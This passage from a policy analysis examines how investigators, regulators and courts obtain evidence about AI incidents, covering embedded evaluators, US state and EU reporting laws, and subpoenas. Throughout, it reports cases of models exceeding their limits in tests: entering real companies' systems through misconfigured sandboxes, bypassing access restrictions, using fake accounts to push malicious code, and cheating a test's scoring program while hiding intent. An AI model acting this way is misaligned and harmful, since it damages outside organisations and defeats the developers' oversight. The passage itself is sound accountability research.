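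Unpublished evidence can change an assessor's mind. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published with redactions. The internal version contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples led the three reviewers to think that models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two particular ways, and that the monitoring was weaker, than the public version implied. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither.

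Cotra (2026), one of the three Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check a company's books against known rules, but an AI evaluator has to use judgement, and the public cannot assess that judgement without seeing the evidence. The same problem arises when an evaluator explains an incident.

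### Incidents that came out during testing

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. In all four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

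The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so the outside inquiry exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had published anything.

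Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but like the Hugging Face inquiry, it depends on a model detecting misconduct by models from the same company.

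In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without a name, an outside researcher cannot ask an affected organisation for its logs and compare them with Anthropic's account.

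Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In another case, the tester published the incident report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5 when the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Because AISI was running the test, it could report the incident without waiting for Anthropic to find it.

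AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training may have made them safer, or they may have been better at recognising a test. AISI could not settle the question by itself. Doing so would probably require training records and access to the models' internals, both of which Anthropic controls.

Anthropic's September assessment states that it covers only its own four cases, and it found no attempt at concealment in them. That finding does not cover Claude's other recent incidents, including one in which the model had invented false identities.

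### The White House Accord and sharing between companies

More companies may soon admit outsiders under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

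Hiring an auditor does not by itself oblige a company to give anyone evidence after an incident. An auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for investigating incidents without reading the records of any incident. The accord would help investigators more if the January standards required companies to preserve incident records and let the auditors read them.

Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This could help one developer avoid a failure that another has already had, but a victim or a deployer outside the Forum has no right to that information.

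### Why a company might stay silent

Because OpenAI was open about Hugging Face, it received demands for more detail and orders to preserve evidence. A company that never searched its own transcripts would have avoided both, at least for a while.

Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal work and lost business, and that being caught after staying silent costs $40 million. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 25%, since a quarter of $40 million is $10 million. An embedded assessor who is free to publish and a victim who keeps good logs both raise that chance. A legal penalty for concealment would raise the cost of being caught. The calculation leaves out conscience and the value of a reputation for candour. Such a reputation may matter a great deal to a company that advertises its concern for safety.

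Companies probably also have less to lose from disclosure when competitors are disclosing similar things. The first company to speak gets most of the attention, and Anthropic published when OpenAI was already in the news. Anthropic encouraged other developers to review their own tests, which was good for safety and in its own interest.

Investigators also have incentives. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR is small, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees are also based. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

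METR's published work is the best evidence against the suspicion that it softens its reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated research, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. In November, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

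The criticism in May did not end METR's relationship with Anthropic, which gave METR more access afterward. This is weaker evidence about other companies, because a company that dislikes criticism can decline to invite METR. Outsiders also cannot see what an evaluator decided to leave out, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that worry about companies' reactions had influenced their drafting.

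Being paid by the provider puts further pressure on an outside investigator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but still needs it to grant access. Accenture would lose both its fee and its access if Anthropic ended the contract.

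Voluntary access still has advantages. It can be quick, as Anthropic's nine-day review of its transcripts showed. It can also bring technical help that is hard to compel, because a subpoena might yield the same documents but is less likely to secure an engineer who is willing to explain them. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic then answered more than 70 questions over two months, according to 春夏冬.

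Providers also have a legitimate reason to limit how many outsiders hold their evidence, since each organisation with a copy of their transcripts gives attackers another place to look for them. METR (2026) disclosed in an update on its security that in March attackers stole one of its credentials for using public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

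### Who cannot use these agreements

The financial firm and its defrauded clients are not parties to any of these contracts. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has said METR's arrangement is not a way for other organisations to obtain information about the company, its customers or its partners. The arrangement also keeps the six assessors' work separate from the rest of METR, so the firm could not find out what they had seen by asking METR.

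Victims of an internal test depend on the provider to tell them what happened. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, and OpenAI investigated jointly with Hugging Face. But the provider decides what goes into a notice, and receiving one doesn't give the victim a right to the transcripts it is based on.

Most regulators are outside these agreements too. AISI could report on Mythos 5 because it was already testing the model, and the White House learned of the incidents involving government websites because Anthropic chose to brief it. A financial regulator investigating the advisory firm could probably demand the firm's records, but it would need the provider's consent or a law that applies to the provider to get the provider's records.

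## What incident-reporting laws make providers disclose

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. These laws cover few incidents, and the reports are mostly short summaries that the companies write themselves. Only the EU's law gives the authority a clear way to ask for more information.

### The three state laws

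The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York column in the table below follows the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

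All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
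- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
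| Trigger | Any of the four events | Same | Same |
| Who reports | Frontier developers; members of the public may | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
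| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use | Same | Same on the reporting form, though the duty itself lists only the first three |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; officials may share it within government | Same | Same |
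| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Can the recipient ask follow-up questions? | The law gives it no such power | The company must name a contact for official inquiries; the office may make rules on further information | The company must name a contact for official inquiries |

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by failing to confirm what it already has reason to believe. But none of the three laws requires a company to search its transcripts for incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that Claude had entered a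 fourth organisation's systems during a test. Even if that case had been reportable, no deadline would have passed before Anthropic noticed it.

The penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, and are small for companies of that size. In the earlier invented example, where disclosure cost $10 million and being caught after silence cost $40 million, silence was cheaper if the chance of being caught was below 25%. A $1 million penalty lowers that threshold only to about 24.4% (10/41). An earlier version of the California bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, but amendments reduced it to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A $10 million penalty would have lowered the threshold to 20%.

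### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the intrusion against the shared definition and concluded, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Three of the four events are easy to rule out. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The fourth event, deception, has several elements, all of which must be present.

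The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena think this may count as deception against the developer, but they note that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The law requires deception against the developer, in this case OpenAI, and the outside researchers' findings in August somewhat strengthen the case that this requirement was met. The agents were trying to get answers obtained by cheating past the test's scoring program, which would have meant misleading OpenAI. One agent also gave its malicious code a harmless description, but that deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

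**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet, so they clearly bypassed a control. But they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception. A scoring program, meanwhile, may not count as a "control". A lawyer for the state would have to show that the deceptive acts themselves subverted the controls.

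The behaviour must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software, but Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met because OpenAI had not designed the test to produce deception or an attack on a real company. A developer could reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking, which is what the agents did. That reply seems weak, because the exemption refers to a test of deceptive behaviour and not to testing in general.

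**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and this intrusion was far from causing mass injury or $1 billion of damage. A reasonable counterargument is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the incident did not show harm on anything like the required scale.

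The law covers an incident only if every element is met, so moderate doubts about each one can make coverage unlikely. Suppose a lawyer sees a 60% chance that a court would find deceptive subversion of controls, an 80% chance that the testing exemption would not apply, and a 40% chance that the court would find increased catastrophic risk. If these judgments are independent, the chance that the law covers the intrusion is about 19%. These numbers are invented, but a company deciding whether to report would face the same kind of calculation.

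If these laws had covered the incident, little would have changed. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, so California's deadline would have been 4 August at the earliest, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before either deadline, and its first public statement contained roughly what the California form requires.

### What the EU requires, and when

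The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems and for the models inside them, and it calls the company responsible for either one a "provider". The supplier of the financial firm's assistant may have built it on another company's model, so "supplier" here means the company that puts the finished system on the market.

The duties on systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, which are systems with certain listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and certain safety-related systems in regulated products. The duties on models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

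In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the high-risk rules. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that were to enforce the rules. The new dates are in the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| | Logs of high-risk systems (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Incidents in high-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) |
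|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably no effect until the high-risk rules apply | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Ordinary operation | A serious incident | A serious incident |
| Who must act | Supplier and deployer, for logs they control | Supplier | The model's developer |
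| Recipient | Authorities that request the logs | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Time limit | Keep logs for at least six months | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Contents | Events useful for spotting risks and monitoring the system | Initial, follow-up and final reports on a standard form | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; more detail under the Code |
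| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, in general whichever is higher | Set by each country; the same ceiling where the AI Office is in charge | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can the recipient ask follow-up questions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Article 73 was not postponed, but it probably covers nothing until December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. Even after that date, the Act will exempt systems already on the market, and further copies of the same type and model, unless their design changes significantly. AI products change constantly, so there will be disputes about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even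 if their design has not changed.

The logging rules would help investigators once they apply. If they had covered the financial firm's assistant, logs from the first day of steering, 1 March, would have survived until at least 1 September. But Article 12 does not list prompts, retrieved documents or the chain of thought among the events to record. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The six-month rule also covers only logs that the supplier or deployer controls. If the model's developer is neither, it could probably keep deleting its own logs after 30 days.

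Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reports usually go to a national authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. Under the 2026 amendments, they go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when the same company made both the system and its general-purpose model. There are exceptions, including some systems that financial institutions provide.

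The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for the date of the incident, when the company detected it, and when the company realised it was reportable. An official could compare the three to see where a delay arose. In its *AI Act* (2025) announcement, the Commission invited comments on the form and on guidance for using it.

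Article 73 has one rule that directly protects evidence. A supplier must investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. No state law has an equivalent. Such a rule could help prevent evidence from being lost, as the agents' messages were when OpenAI rebuilt its compromised system. It would not have applied in that case, because an internal test is not a high-risk system on the market.

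Article 55 is currently the EU's most useful reporting duty because it already applies. It requires developers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the law. Under its Commitment 9, signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving one. The reports should cover the chain of events, the model's role and an analysis of the root cause, including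 the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the reporting template to 4 November 2025.

This is far more than an American state would receive. It is still unclear whether Article 55 covered the Hugging Face intrusion. A cyberattack that exposed datasets and credentials might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if it revealed personal data. OpenAI has signed the Code, and a five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The Commission also could not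 impose fines under this part of the Act until 2 August.

The European penalties could change a company's calculation much more than the American ones. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $300 million. If that were added to the $40 million cost of being caught in the earlier example, silence would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were below about 3% (10/340). The real effect would probably be smaller, since regulators rarely start with the maximum fine.

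### The financial firm's assistant

The case of the assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product is closer to an ordinary AI failure than the Hugging Face intrusion was, and the American laws do not cover it. The definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but if the clients lost $20 million, that would be 2% of the $1 billion threshold. The case does not count as a deception event either, because the assistant misled clients and not the model's developer. The firm or a client could report it through the public channel, but officials do not have to review public reports, and this one would not describe a critical safety incident.

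An assistant that gives investment advice is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not giving investment advice. So neither the logging rules nor Article 73 would apply, even after December 2027.

The result might not improve much if the firm also used the assistant to decide who gets a loan. Financial firms already report major IT incidents under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft guidance requires an additional AI Act report from them only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions or privacy violations. That additional report comes from the firm, which cannot see inside the model.

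Article 55 is the reporting duty most likely to help the clients. If the assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, and a $20 million loss counts as serious harm to property, the developer may have to report the incident to the AI Office. The developer would first have to know about the losses and connect them with its model, and it may learn of both from the firm. The firm's preservation letter of 14 April should therefore describe the harm as well as the records the firm wants saved, so that the developer cannot easily claim later that it was unaware. If the letter contained enough information to start the Code's 15-day limit, a report would be due on 29 April. The Act gives the firm and its clients no right to a copy of the report.

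### How wide the trigger should be

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with a wider reporting trigger. It covered a frontier model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would have fitted much of that description without proof of deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Hochul's objection that the bill as a whole imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law adopted California's definition instead.

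Broad reporting triggers warrant caution because companies need to know what to report and agencies need to be able to read what they receive. All three state laws require officials to review every report from a developer. When Anthropic searched its own transcripts, it flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found only four serious incidents among them. If a law required a report for each warning sign, officials would have trouble finding those four.

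A wide reporting trigger could also discourage internal testing. Developers deliberately provoke deception and escape attempts to find weaknesses before release. If each success created a legal duty to report, a company might design easier tests or look less closely at the results. Arnold and Llerena favour wider reporting, but they warn that when a duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or not at all. Early deadlines can also take staff away from containing an incident.

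Arnold and Llerena argue for a wider trigger mainly because reports under narrow laws arrive too late to be informative. The government would already know about an incident that killed 50 people. For the deception event, officials may need an investigation to find out whether a model deceived anyone, but a report is supposed to help them decide whether to investigate. The laws also need to cover models used only inside a company, because these are often the most capable and may have fewer safeguards. The current definitions include internal models, but the high threshold for harm excludes most of what is likely to go wrong with them.

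The case for requiring reports of more kinds of incidents seems stronger while the reports remain so short. Writing four items about a confirmed intrusion into another company's systems takes little work compared with investigating it, and the report stays confidential. The worry about discouraging tests is more serious, but it applies mainly to events inside the test environment. A law could require a report when a model harms an outsider and exempt successful tests. Nobody yet knows how many reports even the narrow definition produces. Starting in 2027, California must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, which should give some indication.

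### Why a report is not evidence

Even if every law covered the Hugging Face intrusion, an investigator would still need the underlying records. The reports that the American states require do not have to include logs, chain of thought, the system prompt or the model version, so a company could comply by describing a month of misbehaviour in one accurate paragraph.

Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know about the Hugging Face incident, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The four items on the form cover none of these points. OpenAI's voluntary reports and the outside inquiry later covered several of them. Arnold and Llerena also point out that, unfortunately, when disclosure is left to companies, those that volunteer information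 attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

The official who receives a summary also has to trust the developer that wrote it. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should deter outright lies, but a summary can still omit an inconvenient detail, and an official who has only the summary is unlikely to notice. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

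Little of this information reaches victims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California can share the reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The public gets only an annual summary without names, and New York will not publish its first until 2028, nor Illinois until 2029. None of the laws requires a company to notify the people an incident has harmed. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a victim cannot enforce the duty to report.

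Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal problems that never become critical safety incidents. New York includes them among the documents that officials may pass to other parts of government, but California and Illinois do not. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits on sharing because federal agencies are usually better placed than a state to judge a risk to national security.

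An employee might reveal more than a company's report does, for example by describing records the company left out. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection would probably not cover an employee who knew only about the financial firm's losses, unless the developer had also broken the reporting law.

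State laws differ on whether officials who receive an incident report can then obtain the underlying records. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to ask follow-up questions. In New York and Illinois, large developers must name up to three people to receive official inquiries, but the statutes do not explicitly require those people to hand over logs. New York's new office can also make rules, specifically including rules about information after a critical safety incident, and it could use that power to require a detailed second report.

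From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors and show them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditors will check compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, but not with the separate section on incident reports. However, the frameworks must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor may examine that process. The company can stop auditors from taking notes or removing copies.

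In the EU, the Commission can demand further information and, for the systems it supervises directly, order a company to retain data. But under the amended Act, information the AI Office collects with these powers over AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the Act. A defrauded client who wanted the same logs for a lawsuit would have to get them another way.

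## Subpoenas, regulators' powers and lawsuits

A provider that does not volunteer evidence may have to hand it over if a regulator demands it, a judge signs a warrant or someone sues. Each of these can force the release of underlying records that incident reports leave out. But legislators designed most of these powers for other purposes, so investigators often have to fit their questions about a model into a case about consumer deception, a crime or negligence.

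| Route | Who can start it | What it can reach | How long it takes | How a provider can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general's subpoena | The attorney general, when investigating a possible breach of state law | Documents, written answers, testimony | Weeks for a first answer, longer if the company objects | Negotiate, object, or make the state go to court |
| Federal Trade Commission demand | The Commission | The same, including from third parties | Weeks for a first answer; the inquiry can last years | Petition the agency to narrow or cancel it, then fight in court |
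| European Commission request or evaluation | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel | Documentation, other information, access to the model | Each request sets its own deadline | Negotiate, or challenge the decision in the EU's courts |
| Criminal warrant | Police or prosecutors, with a judge's approval | Specified records, including the contents of chats | Often days or weeks | Ask the court to narrow or cancel it |
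| Discovery in a civil suit | Anyone with a claim they can bring to court | Relevant records of the other side and, within limits, of outsiders | Months or years | Object on grounds of relevance, cost, privilege, privacy or trade secrecy |

### What American regulators have demanded

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter that a coalition of states sent to OpenAI in August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then used compulsory legal powers the same month.

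The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, contains 16 requests. It is dated 20 August, six days before OpenAI published its technical report, and sets a deadline of 14 September. The state asked for all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it, all materials on the unreleased prototype, and records of other break-ins by OpenAI's models.

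Alabama also told OpenAI to name every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. These employees can tell investigators which records exist, but they may leave the company. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

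The subpoena bars OpenAI from destroying relevant documents and requires it to report any loss immediately. If a document no longer exists, the company must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. Someone at OpenAI must also swear that the search was complete and that the company withheld nothing except legally privileged material. The form makes no exception for trade secrets. It calls for a hash of each file, but the company creates the hash while preparing the files, so it cannot reveal any earlier change.

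Alabama's lawyers evidently wrote the subpoena with emails and memos in mind. They asked for most documents as page images, which would be a poor way to study an AI agent. The outside researchers at OpenAI worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which would fill nearly two million pages at a million tokens each and 500 words a page. Under the subpoena, companies can supply databases in their original format, which would be much easier to search. Raw reasoning and model settings are not listed by name, but the request for "all Documents" should cover any that OpenAI recorded. The subpoena does not include a request for the state to run the prototype.

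California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena that the office served on OpenAI on 30 September. State law allows the office to issue such subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses to comply, the office can seek a court order, and a company that still refuses risks punishment for contempt.

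The California Attorney General's office sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations.

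In the investigation, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the two figures count the same sort of event, the inquiry roughly tripled the known total. The count does not explain what caused any of the incidents, and it is hard to compare with OpenAI's statement, which Duball reports, that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September.

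Suing gives California access to discovery, the process in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A judge can rule on what OpenAI has to produce. The penalties may matter less to a company of OpenAI's size. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents. The state could argue for a much larger count, such as one violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

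Florida's attorney general also issued subpoenas to OpenAI about how it handles users' threats, and in early June became the first state official to sue the company, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. On 12 June OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general. It covers subjects including advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. OpenAI said it intended to engage constructively.

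The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. These might help an investigator, since an outside evaluator's files could contain evidence that a provider's own answer omits. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

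A company has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand. If it still refuses to comply, the agency must go to federal court. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to cooperate here too. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, so the public does not know what either company has handed over. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to produce sensitive records, but it also means that Hugging Face, for instance, learns nothing from the inquiry unless the agency sues or publishes its findings.

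### The European Commission's powers over models

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. The Commission does not need to suspect that the provider misled its customers, but its request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

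Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The office can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including access to source code. The article does not mention weights, but that phrase could cover them. An evaluation could let an expert change a prompt and run the model again, whereas American subpoenas usually produce documents.

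A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the reporting duty in Article 55. Providers can discuss a request with the AI Office beforehand or challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

A company that builds a product on another company's model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The supplier of the financial firm's assistant could therefore prompt an inquiry, but it would have no right to see the evidence. The firm only uses the assistant, so it would probably have to persuade its supplier to complain.

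These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and there is not yet a public record of their use comparable to that of the American subpoenas. Like Article 55, they may not apply to an internal prototype. Article 92 also does not require a provider to have kept the version that caused an incident.

### Warrants for chat data

Police and prosecutors usually need a warrant to read someone's chats. They must specify which records they want and convince a judge that those records probably contain evidence of a crime. The provider can ask the court to narrow the warrant, but it cannot simply decline.

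In October 2025, Forbes reported the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security suspected a man of running websites for child abuse material. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, so investigators could ask OpenAI for records of whoever had typed them. The same method could help identify the operator of a scam chatbot once investigators know whose model it runs on.

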